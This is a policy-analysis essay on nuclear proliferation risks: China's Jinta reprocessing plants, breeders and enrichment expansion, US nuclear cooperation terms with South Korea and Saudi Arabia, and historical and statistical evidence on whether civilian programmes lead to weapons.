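The plutonium plants are at Jinta, in the desert of Gansu province, on a site belonging to the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation. The site has three reprocessing plants, each probably able to handle 200 tonnes of spent fuel a year, a quarter of Rokkasho's design capacity. The plants are next to a line for making up to 20 tonnes of MOX fuel a year.

The government has not said whether any of these plants is running. Zhang (2026), in *China has started operation of its demonstration reprocessing plant*, concludes from satellite images and Chinese accounts that the first one started by mid-2025 and perhaps as early as late 2024. Reprocessing needs heat, which at Jinta seems to come from a gas-fired steam plant with six tall stacks. Images from 11 November 2024 and 26 January 2026 show plumes above the stacks.

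The plumes suggest that the plant is operating, but they show only that the boilers are on, which could also happen during tests. They are also easiest to see in cold weather, so their absence from a summer image proves little. Kobayashi (2026), in *China’s Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing Facility Begins Operation*, agrees that the first plant has probably started. But he dates the regular steam only from January 2026 and cites Zhang for it, so his agreement adds less than a fully independent finding would.

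Zhang used bidding and purchase notices, along with images, to establish that work on the second plant began in late 2019. A 2018 post on the website of one of the corporation's engineering companies helped him locate the MOX line. Such documents are good evidence of what a company intended to build or buy, but they cannot show that the equipment works.

The two analysts disagree about the second plant. Zhang judged from images taken in November 2024 that construction was complete, and thinks the plant may already be operating. Kobayashi saw in an image from the same month that parts of the plant still had no roof, and he expects it to be able to start by the early 2030s. Equipping and testing the first plant took about five years, which makes the later date plausible, though engineers may have worked faster the second time. The third plant is still under construction. Both analysts think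 the MOX building is finished, but neither can tell whether it is making fuel.

### The plutonium balance

Plutonium makes up about 1 percent of spent fuel, so a plant that can reprocess 200 tonnes of spent fuel a year separates about 2 tonnes of plutonium annually at full capacity. Zhang assumes that a CFR-600 running on Chinese MOX would need about 5.5 tonnes of MOX a year, containing about 1 tonne of plutonium. One plant could therefore supply two breeders. The table extends his figures to other combinations.

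| Plants at full capacity | Breeders using Chinese MOX | Separated per year | Used per year | Left over per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | None | 2 tonnes | 0 | 2 tonnes |
| One | One | 2 tonnes | 1 tonne | 1 tonne |
| Two | One | 4 tonnes | 1 tonne | 3 tonnes |
| Two | Two | 4 tonnes | 2 tonnes | 2 tonnes |

China's military stock is about 3 tonnes, so with two plants and one breeder the surplus would match it every year.

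For now the first row is probably the closest to reality. The first breeder runs on highly enriched uranium from Russia, and an industry source told Zhang that the second does too. According to Russian publications cited by the Institute for Science and International Security, the two countries' joint work is expected to produce pilot batches of MOX in 2034. If the breeders used no Chinese plutonium until then, the first Jinta plant alone could accumulate about 16 tonnes in eight years. It will probably produce less, because new reprocessing plants seldom run at full capacity at first.

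China's pilot plant, also in Gansu, opened around 2010 and can separate about 500 kg of plutonium a year. In its last declaration, China reported a civilian stock of 40.9 kg at the end of 2016. Zhang estimates that the stock has since grown to 4 or 5 tonnes, based on a conference report that the plant reached its nominal capacity in 2017. Kobayashi thinks the plant did not run steadily until about 2019, which would make the total nearer 3.5 tonnes. Either figure would exceed the central estimate of the military stock.

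### Why a surplus does not show intent

As with Japan's stock, these quantities matter whatever the Chinese government now intends. In the preface to an earlier study, New Paradigms Forum's *China's Quest for a Huge, Weapons-Usable Plutonium Stockpile* warns that the civilian programme will give the government enormous additional amounts of weapons-usable plutonium.

A plutonium surplus is poor evidence of a plan to make weapons, because a purely civilian breeder programme would probably produce one too. A breeder's first load of fuel takes much more plutonium than a year's refuelling. The Institute for Science and International Security estimates that a full CFR-600 core holds about 12 tonnes of MOX with 20 to 30 percent plutonium, which works out at 2.4 to 3.6 tonnes of plutonium. A government expecting to build several breeders would therefore have reason to stockpile it. Surpluses also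 arise when reactors are late or never built, as in Japan. IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) lists 116.8 tonnes of civilian plutonium owned by Britain, more than twenty times Zhang's estimate for China.

The Jinta surplus is also reactor-grade. The Institute for Science and International Security, which is generally suspicious of the programme, thinks China is unlikely to use this material in warheads because it would affect their design and reliability. The Pentagon worries about the weapons-grade plutonium that forms in the breeders' blankets, and Zhang's balance does not include that plutonium. A few hundred kilograms of it would be more worrying than several tonnes from power-station fuel.

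### The military reading

Those who suspect a military purpose point first to China's lapsed plutonium declarations. In the 1990s, nine countries, including all five nuclear-weapon states, agreed to guidelines under which they would publish their civilian plutonium holdings each year. In a September 2017 note, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2017), China referred to its "commitment" under these guidelines. It then stopped reporting without giving a reason, and by March 2026 it had filed nothing for any year from 2017 to 2024. The United States also skipped its report for 2023 but included some of the missing figures in its next one.

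China's own descriptions of the breeders add to the suspicion. According to an earlier Pentagon report, China has called the CFR-600 a "national defense investment project" subject to the rules for military nuclear facilities, but Chinese officials say publicly that the reactor has no military use.

China might also need more plutonium. Estimates put its military stock at 2.9 tonnes, give or take 0.6 tonnes, all of it made before the early 1990s. Zhang calculates that 2.9 tonnes is enough for about 830 modern warheads. On the same assumptions, 1,000 warheads would take about 3.5 tonnes, which is the top of the estimated range. Kobayashi's limit is much higher, at about 1,500 warheads, because he treats the 2.9 tonnes as what remains after China built its present arsenal, whereas Zhang includes the plutonium already in warheads. The Institute for Science and International Security thinks China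 will probably need a new source if it wants more than 1,000 warheads, but considers the calculation uncertain.

The Pentagon states that the breeders will "reestablish China's ability to produce weapons-grade plutonium". This claim about ability is fairly safe. Showing that China has decided to use the ability would require different evidence, such as signs that blanket plutonium was going to a weapons plant, and no such evidence has been published.

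### The civilian reading

China's ambitious nuclear power programme would explain an interest in breeders. The country had 64 power reactors in operation and 38 under construction in September 2026. The government wants about 110 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2030, according to Xinhua's *Hualong One nuclear power unit starts operation in south China* (2026). Planners worry that uranium may become scarce, which is the usual argument for breeders. However, the two CFR-600s would supply only about 1 percent of the 2030 target. The energy argument therefore depends on later breeders that China has not built, and other countries' experience gives little reason to expect them to be cheap.

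The programme is also much older than the present weapons build-up. *Is Russia Helping China Expand Its Nuclear Weapons Program?*, by Rust and a colleague at the Union of Concerned Scientists, traces Chinese plans for such reactors to the 1960s and Russian cooperation to 1992. The two countries negotiated the supply of enriched uranium for a small experimental breeder in 1999, nearly 20 years before American intelligence agencies found hundreds of new missile silos. The article also argues that China has more efficient ways to make weapons plutonium, and that the end of reporting may reflect a wider change in China's attitude to transparency.

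The history is good evidence that the breeders did not begin as part of the current build-up, but France and India both found military uses for reactors that had long been justified on energy grounds. The efficiency argument is weaker. A purpose-built military reactor might well make plutonium more simply, but a government that has already paid for a breeder to generate electricity would get the blanket plutonium at little extra cost. British ministers reasoned in much the same way about Hinkley Point in 1958.

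Russia's conditions are a more direct reason for confidence. IPFM's *Russian laws prohibit military use of HEU supplied to China* (2024) quotes a 1996 agreement between the two countries and Russian export rules, both of which exclude "any military purposes". The export rules also cover items made from what Russia supplies. A 2018 agreement on the CFR-600 repeats the ban and extends it to material, equipment and facilities that China produces with Russian technology. According to IPFM's *Russia to supply MOX fuel for China's CFR-600 reactor* (2024), the ban covers the plutonium from both reactors. This wording is much clearer than that of Canada's 1956 agreement with India, which did not clearly rule out a "peaceful" explosion.

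The Institute for Science and International Security replies that the 2018 agreement names only one demonstration reactor and may not cover the second. If the second reactor is using Russian fuel, this objection matters much less for now, because the export rules apply to the fuel wherever China burns it. The objection would become important again if China switched that reactor to its own fuel.

Enforcement is a more serious problem. The Russian terms do not include the annual exchange of information that the United States obtained in its 2015 agreement with China. Russia might not learn of a diversion, and it might not object if it did, because its war in Ukraine has made it dependent on Chinese trade. Breaking its word would still hurt China, which wants to export reactors and would expect similar promises from the buyers.

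### Enrichment may matter more

Most of this debate has been about plutonium. Zhang (2026) argues in *China's Uranium Enrichment Expansion* that analysts should pay as much attention to highly enriched uranium, which modern Chinese warheads probably also need. He estimates that the 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium China made for weapons before 1987 is enough for about 700 warheads, fewer than its plutonium would allow, and that 1,000 warheads would require about 6 tonnes more.

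China has the plants to make it. Zhang expects its enrichment capacity to reach 15.4 million separative work units a year by the end of 2026, about double the 2020 level. The separative work unit is the industry's measure of enrichment effort. From 2010 to 2025, China produced about 92 million units and imported 54 million. Its power reactors needed 89 million and it exported 17 million, leaving a surplus of about 41 million.

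Zhang suspects one site in particular, Emeishan in Sichuan province. China has offered its other two large enrichment sites, Lanzhou and Hanzhong, for IAEA safeguards, but Emeishan is outside even the national regulator's civilian oversight. He estimates that the other two sites and imports could meet civilian needs until 2035. Yet satellite images show that builders started a fourth large plant at Emeishan in late 2024 and apparently finished it in April 2026 (Zhang 2026, *Rapid expansion of China's enrichment capacity at Emeishan*).

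If Emeishan had made only weapons-grade uranium since it opened, it could have produced about 120 tonnes by 2025, which Zhang considers enough for about 6,000 warheads. The extra capacity, like the surplus plutonium, shows what China could do. Satellite images can show a centrifuge hall, but not how highly the operators enrich the uranium inside.

Zhang calls his evidence "circumstantial". He gives weight to timing, because the arsenal and enrichment capacity have both grown quickly in recent years. But on his figures, China already had enough enriched uranium for all the warheads it possessed in 2025, so it did not need the new plants to build them. Reactor construction has also picked up, which gives the enrichment expansion a commercial explanation. NPEC, the American policy group that published his paper, acknowledges that most experts still consider the expansion civilian. Zhang's strongest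 point is that China has kept Emeishan outside civilian oversight and that its civilian programme does not appear to need the plant.

### Which disclosures would help?

The easiest step would be for China to resume its annual plutonium reports, as Zhang and Kobayashi both recommend. A declared figure would replace estimates of the civilian stock, which now range from about 3.5 to 5 tonnes, and yearly changes would show roughly how much plutonium Jinta was separating. China would not have to accept inspectors. About 232 of the 379 tonnes that other countries declared for 2024 are also outside international safeguards, so China would be doing no more than Russia or the United States. But the reports do not record the plutonium's grade, and nobody independently checks the figures for material outside safeguards.

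It would be more useful for China to declare how much blanket material it has removed from the breeders, where the material is stored and whether anyone has reprocessed it. This would address the Pentagon's concern directly. Russia could help by confirming that its peaceful-use terms cover both reactors and by asking China for regular accounts of the plutonium they make.

On enrichment, Zhang wants China to explain the status of its Emeishan plant. Publishing the capacity of each plant would let outsiders check his estimate of the surplus, but only inspection could establish whether Emeishan was making material for weapons. China would be unlikely to allow inspection if it was.

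China could also offer the breeders and the Jinta plants for safeguards, as it has done with Lanzhou and Hanzhong. This would be by far the strongest assurance, although China could later withdraw the plants and reactors from safeguards. The third Jinta plant is the best place to start because it is still under construction, so inspectors could examine it before the rooms become radioactive, as they did at Rokkasho.

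## Export conditions: South Korea and Saudi Arabia

China already has enrichment and reprocessing plants, so foreign suppliers cannot withhold them. Most countries have neither, and a supplier can sell them reactors for electricity while withholding the plants that would turn uranium or spent fuel into weapons material. The United States has tried to separate peaceful from military aims in this way since the 1970s. It is now discussing an exception for South Korea and has signed an agreement with Saudi Arabia that could allow another.

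### The turn against reprocessing

South Korea was one of the first countries where the United States tried this policy. President Park Chung Hee began a secret weapons effort in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions from the country. In 1975 his government arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The stated purpose was civilian, although South Korea did not yet have a working power reactor. American officials warned that the purchase would endanger the alliance and the loans for South Korea's next American reactor, and in January 1976 South Korea cancelled the purchase. The threat worked because South Korea depended on the United States for both its defence and its reactors.

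In October 1976 President Gerald Ford announced that American reprocessing should not go ahead unless the world could control the risk of proliferation. He also asked other suppliers to stop exporting enrichment and reprocessing plants for at least three years. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 then strengthened American control over what foreign customers did with their spent fuel. Because the United States was giving up reprocessing at home, it could more easily defend asking others to do the same, though this did not satisfy Japan.

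### What a 123 agreement controls

American companies cannot export reactors, their main components or reactor fuel without a 123 agreement, named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act. The Arms Control Association (2026) lists nine conditions that the law sets for these agreements. A partner without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material and may not use American exports for any military purpose. If the partner tests a nuclear device or violates its safeguards agreement, the United States can demand the exports back, but that right would be hard to use because a used power station cannot be shipped back.

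American consent rights are more useful. The partner needs American permission to enrich or reprocess material that came from the United States or was produced in American equipment, including the plutonium in an American reactor's spent fuel. The United States can give this consent in advance, as it did for Japan. But the right does not cover material with no American connection, so a country that buys a Russian reactor and Russian fuel can reprocess that fuel without American consent.

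The law does not require partners to give up enrichment and reprocessing altogether. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) gave up both in a 2009 agreement that became known as the "gold standard". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* (2026), the United States may end cooperation if the UAE has enrichment or reprocessing facilities on its territory. The UAE has still been able to build four South Korean reactors. But in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Menton (2026) counts only two agreements out of 26 that meet the standard, those with the UAE and Taiwan.

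In 2011, after long American lobbying, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members, tightened its guidelines on enrichment and reprocessing exports. A supplier should approve these exports only if the buyer has full safeguards in force and either has an Additional Protocol in force or, until then, is applying "appropriate safeguards agreements" with the IAEA, including a regional accounting system. This alternative suited Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other and have no Additional Protocol. The guidelines are not legally binding, and each government decides how to apply them.

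### South Korea: from buyer to exporter

South Korea now designs and exports reactors, so the United States can no longer influence it much by threatening to withhold them. However, the 123 agreement between the two countries, renewed in 2015, still limits what South Korea may do with American-origin fuel. A joint commission can approve enrichment to below 20 percent, but for a decade Washington opposed using that provision.

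President Trump reversed this position after meeting President Lee Jae Myung in October 2025. In a joint fact sheet that November, the United States said it "supports the process that will lead to" civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, within the existing agreement and American law. It also approved the construction of nuclear-powered submarines. The fact sheet gave no date for enrichment or reprocessing and did not itself grant consent to either. According to the Arms Control Association, the enrichment programme under discussion would not use American technology.

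South Korea's civilian reasons resemble Japan's. It imports its enriched uranium, its spent-fuel pools are filling up, and it wants the rights that Japan has had since 1988. But opinion polls regularly find that about 70 percent of South Koreans want their country to have nuclear weapons, and Park's government once tried to build them. Lee's government says it does not want them. A reprocessing plant would also end what remains of the 1992 declaration in which both Koreas renounced such plants, though North Korea broke that promise long ago.

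Formal negotiations on carrying out the summit agreements opened in Seoul on 2 June 2026, according to *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines as Seoul steps up peninsula* (Park, 2026). By July, the South Korean news agency Newspim (2026) was reporting that the talks on enrichment and reprocessing were moving far more slowly than expected. *Seoul’s deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington* (Ji, 2026) reports that one reason for the holdup in nuclear cooperation is delays to the large investments South Korea promised to make in the United States as part of the same bargain. If so, the obstacle is at least partly a trade dispute, and settling it could revive the plan without resolving any concern about plutonium.

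South Korea's planned nuclear submarines need a separate agreement because a 123 agreement excludes military uses. Bahk (2026), in *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval*, reports that Seoul is seeking one under Section 91 of the Atomic Energy Act, which covers military nuclear cooperation. The country's arms procurement agency approved a basic strategy for the project on 6 November. It plans to start in 2027 and to have the first submarine in service in the late 2030s, but it has not yet secured American fuel.

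The NPT bans only nuclear explosives, so it does not prohibit submarine reactors, even though their use is military. A standard safeguards agreement also lets a government withdraw material from normal inspection to fuel a naval reactor, under terms arranged with the IAEA. It therefore makes sense to keep talks on submarine fuel separate from talks on civilian enrichment, so that a civilian enrichment plant does not end up supplying the navy. The separation might not last if Washington refused to supply the fuel, because South Korea would then have a reason to make its own.

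The South Korean national security adviser, Wi Sung-lac, said on arriving in Washington on 8 December that there had been little progress on enrichment, reprocessing or the submarines in a year, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo (2026). He hoped to give the talks new momentum.

### What the Saudi agreement allows

Saudi Arabia has no power reactors and burns oil and gas for nearly all its electricity. It plans to begin with two reactors of 1,400 megawatts each. If plutonium output is scaled up from that of the two reactors once promised to North Korea, they would make roughly 560 kg a year, or 70 significant quantities. Without a reprocessing plant, that plutonium would stay in the spent fuel.

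In a non-binding 2008 memorandum, Saudi Arabia said it intended to buy fuel on the world market instead of enriching or reprocessing. By 2019 its energy minister wanted the full fuel cycle, starting with Saudi uranium. The economic case for this is poor. The IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency judged in a joint publication that the country's known deposits would be "severely uneconomic" to mine, and a country with no reactors has no immediate use for an enrichment plant.

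Saudi leaders have been unusually open about when they might want a bomb. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed one, "we will follow suit as soon as possible". There is no evidence that Saudi Arabia has broken its NPT obligations, and it says its programme is peaceful. That claim and the crown prince's threat could both be sincere, since the threat depends on what Iran does. An exporter could therefore judge Saudi intentions correctly today and still not know whether a plant is safe to supply.

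American and Saudi negotiators disagreed for more than a decade about enrichment, reprocessing and the Additional Protocol. According to Davenport's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (2026), the two countries' energy ministers signed a nuclear cooperation agreement on 20 and 22 July 2026. The administration sent it to Congress on 24 August. The agreement is due to last 30 years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

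| | UAE, 2009 | South Korea, under negotiation | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | The US may end cooperation | Possible below 20 percent with joint approval | Possible after a study and written agreement |
| Reprocessing | The US may end cooperation | US supports it in principle | Not renounced; US consent rights apply |
| Additional Protocol | Yes | Yes | No |

The U.S.-Saudi agreement provides for a two-year joint study of enrichment and of conversion, the step that prepares uranium for enrichment. It does not oblige the United States to supply an enrichment plant. The study must consider the risk of proliferation as well as the economics. If both governments then agree in writing, Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium covered by the agreement to 5 percent. Enriching it to as high as 20 percent would require another study. The 20 percent limit matters because most of the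 work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is done by that point.

Trump's post that "There will be no enrichment of material!" is hard to reconcile with the text, which describes a path to enrichment. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, was closer to the text when he said there was no reason to bring enrichment to Saudi Arabia in the near term.

The public documents are less detailed on reprocessing. Saudi Arabia has not renounced it, but it would need American consent to reprocess spent fuel covered by the agreement, and would have to do so at a site open to the additional inspections. Without that consent, the kingdom could separate plutonium only by using material and equipment from elsewhere.

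Nephew (2026), in *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought*, argues that these terms are stricter than earlier press reports suggested. Nephew, a former American official who worked on the Iran negotiations, notes that the agreement forbids transferring restricted data, a legal category that includes secret information about making nuclear material. Any American enrichment plant in the kingdom would have to be a "black box", which Saudis could host without learning how the machines worked. He also thinks the central role of American suppliers would give Washington an effective veto over Saudi projects.

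A black box would protect the technology better than an ordinary export. The Arms Control Association doubts that it would keep the technology secret, because information could leak during the joint study or through a Saudi regulator's questions. A Saudi government could also seize the plant after a dispute. The consultants of 1946 saw the same danger in putting international plants on national territory.

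The veto is less certain than Nephew suggests, since it depends on Saudi Arabia continuing to work with the United States. The Wall Street Journal reported that if the study recommends against enrichment, the kingdom may pursue it alone or with another country after ten years. That provision is not in the public text but may be in one of two confidential letters that accompany the agreement, so outsiders cannot tell how long the veto would last.

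### Covered sites and undeclared ones

Saudi Arabia has had a full safeguards agreement since 2009 but has refused an Additional Protocol. The United States instead negotiated a bilateral safeguards agreement that the IAEA would carry out. At "covered sites", where American and Saudi organisations work together, inspectors would have much the same powers as under an Additional Protocol. The IAEA's Board must approve the arrangement before nuclear cooperation starts.

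The difference is in inspectors' access to the rest of the country. In a November 2026 brief urging senators to reject the agreement, the Arms Control Association warns that inspectors would have no assured access to undeclared sites, to centrifuge research that uses no uranium, or to Saudi Arabia's own uranium mines and mills. If the IAEA could not resolve its question by visiting a covered site, the two governments would only have to consult the agency about what to do next.

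Inspectors could still ask for a special inspection, as they did at Yongbyon, but Saudi Arabia could refuse it, as North Korea did. Recent reports give the concern about undeclared sites some basis. According to the administration's published assessment, Saudi Arabia denied reports that it had worked with China on a plant to process uranium ore, and declined to comment on reports of an undeclared nuclear site. These reports do not prove a violation, but an Additional Protocol helps inspectors settle such questions.

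South Korea's own history is a good argument for requiring an Additional Protocol. In 2004, while preparing its first declarations under its new protocol, the government told the IAEA that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium four years earlier. It also acknowledged a small plutonium experiment from the 1980s. These laboratory trials fell far short of a weapons programme, but they took place while inspectors were regularly visiting the country's declared reactors, and inspections limited to declared sites might never have revealed them.

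Wright defended the Saudi terms by saying that only two American partners had adopted the Additional Protocol. Because all but two partners, Argentina and Brazil, have adopted it, Menton thinks Wright confused the protocol with the gold standard, a commitment to renounce enrichment and reprocessing. Supporters of the Saudi terms are right that few countries have accepted the gold standard, but this does not justify leaving out the protocol, which most countries accept.

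### Would Riyadh buy elsewhere?

The administration mainly argues that having no agreement would hurt American influence. In a report to Congress quoted by PBS, it blamed past "inaction and indecision" for letting competitors gain ground. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) promises exports and jobs from a partnership worth billions of dollars, and claims "the highest standards of nuclear safety and nonproliferation". Under the agreement, Saudi Arabia commits to working with "qualified suppliers" for its reactors, fuel and other fuel-cycle activities.

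The argument that rivals could sell to Saudi Arabia if the United States does not is strong for reactors. Chinese, French, Russian and South Korean companies have all been contenders to build the first two, and a Russian or Chinese sale would not automatically give the United States consent rights. With American involvement, Washington would also know more about the programme and could withdraw its cooperation if Saudi behaviour changed.

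The argument is much weaker for enrichment. Neither Russia nor China has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology, although both have cooperated with it on nuclear matters. Russia's state company prefers to sell fuel for the whole life of its reactors, so it has a commercial reason not to help customers make their own fuel. Both governments belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and should follow its 2011 conditions. The United States could probably have competed for the reactors while refusing to discuss an enrichment plant, though Saudi Arabia might have rejected that offer, as it did for years.

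The commercial benefits are uncertain too. The two governments can agree to add foreign companies to the list of qualified suppliers. Critics also expect American reactors to cost more and take longer to build than Russian or South Korean ones. The Bush administration expected reactor sales from its agreement with India as well, but no American company has sold India a reactor since the agreement took effect in 2008.

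### Precedent and American plutonium

Critics worry as much about other buyers as about Saudi Arabia. The United States has never supplied enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons. Under its 2009 agreement, the UAE can ask to renegotiate if a neighbour gets better terms from Washington. The Arms Control Association's *From Rulemaker to Rulebreaker?* (2026) argues that the Saudi agreement also undermines the 2011 supplier guidelines that the United States worked for years to obtain. The administration might answer that its bilateral arrangement counts as an "appropriate" safeguards agreement. But its published assessment does not discuss the guidelines, and another supplier could use the same argument to justify sales to a less friendly customer. Iran could also cite the Saudi agreement in response to any American demand that it stop enriching.

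American domestic policy has made it harder for the United States to ask other countries for restraint. In May 2025, a Trump administration executive order halted most of a plan to dilute and bury surplus weapons plutonium and directed the Energy Department to offer the material to companies as reactor fuel. That October, the department invited applications for roughly 20 tonnes, or about 2,500 significant quantities.

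The plan has a reasonable defence. This plutonium is already separated, so no one has to reprocess spent fuel to obtain it. A reactor that consumed it would reduce the stock. The United States has plenty of nuclear weapons and gains no military capability from the programme. Earlier administrations also planned to turn surplus plutonium into MOX fuel, but rising costs ended the project in 2018.

Three Democrats in Congress, including Senator Edward Markey, objected in September 2025 that putting weapons-usable plutonium into commerce would reverse decades of bipartisan policy. Private companies would have to guard and account for the plutonium, and their demand for it as fuel might outlast the surplus and become a reason to reprocess. American diplomats would then be asking other countries to avoid a fuel that the United States was promoting. The objection is persuasive mainly because the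 same order supports commercial reprocessing. Disposing of the Cold War surplus would set little precedent by itself, but if the United States built a new industry to separate more plutonium, its diplomats would find it difficult to tell South Korea that it did not need one.

### The Senate vote

A 123 agreement that meets all nine legal conditions takes effect unless Congress passes a resolution against it within 90 days of continuous session. Since the president can veto the resolution, in practice opponents need two-thirds of both houses. *US Senate narrowly rejects bid to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal* (Zengerle, 2026) reports that the Senate voted 50 to 49 on 8 December 2026 against taking up a resolution from Markey and his fellow Democrat Jeff Merkley. Three Republicans voted with the Democrats.

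In November 2025, Jim Risch, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, said that any Saudi agreement should meet the gold standard. He later defended one that did not, telling the Senate that "We want them to do this with us". Secretary of State Marco Rubio had also changed his position. As a senator, he had written a bill with Markey that would have required Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol and renounce enrichment and reprocessing.

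The agreement was expected to enter into force later in December, according to *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), an analysis by AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf. White House officials still insisted that cooperation would go ahead only if Saudi Arabia joined the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognised Israel. The agreement does not include that condition, and the Saudi government has not publicly accepted it.

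The Democrats won both houses in November's elections, and the resolution's sponsors plan to return to the issue when the new Congress meets in January. Congress could pass a law making export licences depend on an Additional Protocol, much as an earlier Congress attached conditions to exports to China. Trump could veto such a law. But Saudi Arabia has not yet chosen a reactor, and the enrichment study will take two years, so a later president and Congress may decide whether the kingdom gets a plant.

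## Do civilian programmes lead to weapons? The cases and the statistics

Whether Saudi Arabia should have an enrichment plant depends partly on how often civilian nuclear programmes have led to weapons elsewhere. Case histories show how this can happen, but historians tend to study the countries that came close to a bomb. Statistical studies also include the many countries that never tried to build one, but they have to reduce each country to a few numbers.

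### Eight programmes compared

| Programme | Stated purpose | Sensitive step | Rules in force | How suspicion arose | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, Calder Hall | Electricity and weapons | Early fuel removal, reprocessing | No ban on weapons use, no IAEA inspection | Government stated the military purpose in 1955 | Questions in Parliament | Weapons plutonium from power stations |
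| India, CIRUS | Research | Reprocessing | Promises of peaceful use, no inspection | India would not rule out "peaceful" explosions | Warnings, then a cut-off of supplies | Explosion in 1974, later an arsenal |
| South Korea, 1970s | Electricity | Order for a reprocessing plant | NPT from 1975 | Order came before any power reactor worked | US threats to the alliance and to loans | Order cancelled in 1976 |
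| North Korea, Yongbyon | Experimental power, research | Reprocessing | NPT, full safeguards from 1992 | Samples contradicted the declaration | Freeze in exchange for oil and reactors | Eight-year freeze, then weapons |
| Iran, Arak | Isotopes, research | Heavy-water reactor | NPT, full safeguards | Secret heavy-water plant, poor fit with purpose | Redesign, later bombing | No plutonium made |
| Japan | Fuel, waste management | Reprocessing | NPT, Additional Protocol, US consent | Large stock, gaps in accounts | More inspection, promise to cut the stock | Tonnes of separated plutonium, no weapon |
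| China, breeders | Electricity | Breeding, reprocessing | Voluntary safeguards, Russian conditions | End of plutonium reports, arms build-up | Calls for disclosure | Purpose still in dispute |
| Saudi Arabia | Electricity | Possible enrichment | NPT, full safeguards, no Additional Protocol | Crown prince's 2018 remark, poor economics | US agreement and joint study | No reactor yet |

Seven of these eight governments stated only peaceful purposes. Of those seven, India and North Korea went on to make nuclear explosives with the plutonium, and South Korea was secretly pursuing a weapon when it ordered its plant. There is no proof that the other four of the seven had a military purpose. A government's stated purpose is therefore a poor guide, and it is more useful to ask whether inspectors were monitoring the relevant plant.

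No government in the eight cases is known to have diverted a significant quantity of plutonium from a plant that the IAEA was inspecting. This is encouraging, but a diversion that inspectors missed would not appear in any history.

Most of the plutonium that reached weapons came from plants without inspectors. Operators at Calder Hall and CIRUS did not have to falsify records or deceive inspectors. North Korea also carried out its first undeclared separation before its safeguards agreement took effect. The obvious remedy is to extend safeguards to more plants, such as India's breeder at Kalpakkam and China's reprocessing plants at Jinta, which are still not covered.

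A government can also leave its inspected plants alone and build others in secret, as Iraq did after 1981 and North Korea did with enrichment. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) argues that a government hoping to escape notice is better off without nuclear power stations, because they attract inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies. In 1983, when Iraq was turning from reactors to enrichment, the CIA found "no identifiable nuclear weapon program" there. It thought Iraq could get a bomb by the 1990s only if a foreign supplier soon provided a large reactor, preferably a power reactor.

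A government can also use inspected material openly, as North Korea did in 2003 when it reprocessed the fuel that inspectors had monitored for eight years. Safeguards gave other governments warning but could not stop the reprocessing.

Outside pressure worked best before a country had built its sensitive facilities. South Korea cancelled its order for a reprocessing plant, but Canada cut off nuclear aid to India too late to affect the CIRUS reactor or the Trombay reprocessing plant.

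### Do cooperation agreements raise the risk?

The best-known statistical case against civilian nuclear aid is Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009), which used more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving such aid were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced a security threat. Training scientists or supplying a research reactor had this effect too, so Fuhrmann concludes that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

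He argues that this happens because aid changes both what a government can do and what it wants. Foreign training and equipment make a bomb cheaper to build, and they also create a nuclear bureaucracy whose scientists and officials may come to favour building one. India's programme fits this fairly well, since Bhabha's organisation grew with foreign help and kept a military option open before any prime minister had decided to use it.

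The method is easiest to follow in Fuhrmann, in *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, his 2008 dissertation. He counted how many agreements each country had accumulated by each year and fitted a Cox model, a standard tool for studying how long it takes for something to happen:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h(t) is the hazard, roughly the chance that a country without a weapons programme will start one in year t. The baseline h₀(t) is the same for all countries. Each x is a characteristic of the country, such as its wealth or its number of agreements, and each b is the estimated strength of that characteristic's effect. For agreements, b was 0.106, so each additional agreement multiplied the hazard by exp(0.106), or about 1.11. He estimated the chance of acquiring a weapon in the same way.

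| Change in a country's circumstances | Hazard of starting a programme | Hazard of acquiring a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| One more cooperation agreement | +11% | +12% |
| A lasting rivalry with another state | +868% | +900% |
| Enough industry to pass a set threshold | +325% | +16,200% |

One agreement has a small effect compared with a rivalry, but countries sign many agreements. Argentina went from 15 in 1968 to 23 in 1978, when, according to one widely used dataset, it started a weapons programme. Fuhrmann calculates that the eight additional agreements raised its hazard of starting one by 88 percent, adding 11 percent for each. But the increases compound in a Cox model, so his estimate for a single agreement implies a total rise of about 130 percent.

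The industrial figure for acquisition is too large to take literally and suggests that very few cases determine the result. The estimate for agreements is also less secure than it looks, because its significance depends on which dates are used for weapons programmes. In the model behind the table, the effect on starting a programme is significant at the usual 5 percent level with one set of dates, but only at the 10 percent level with another.

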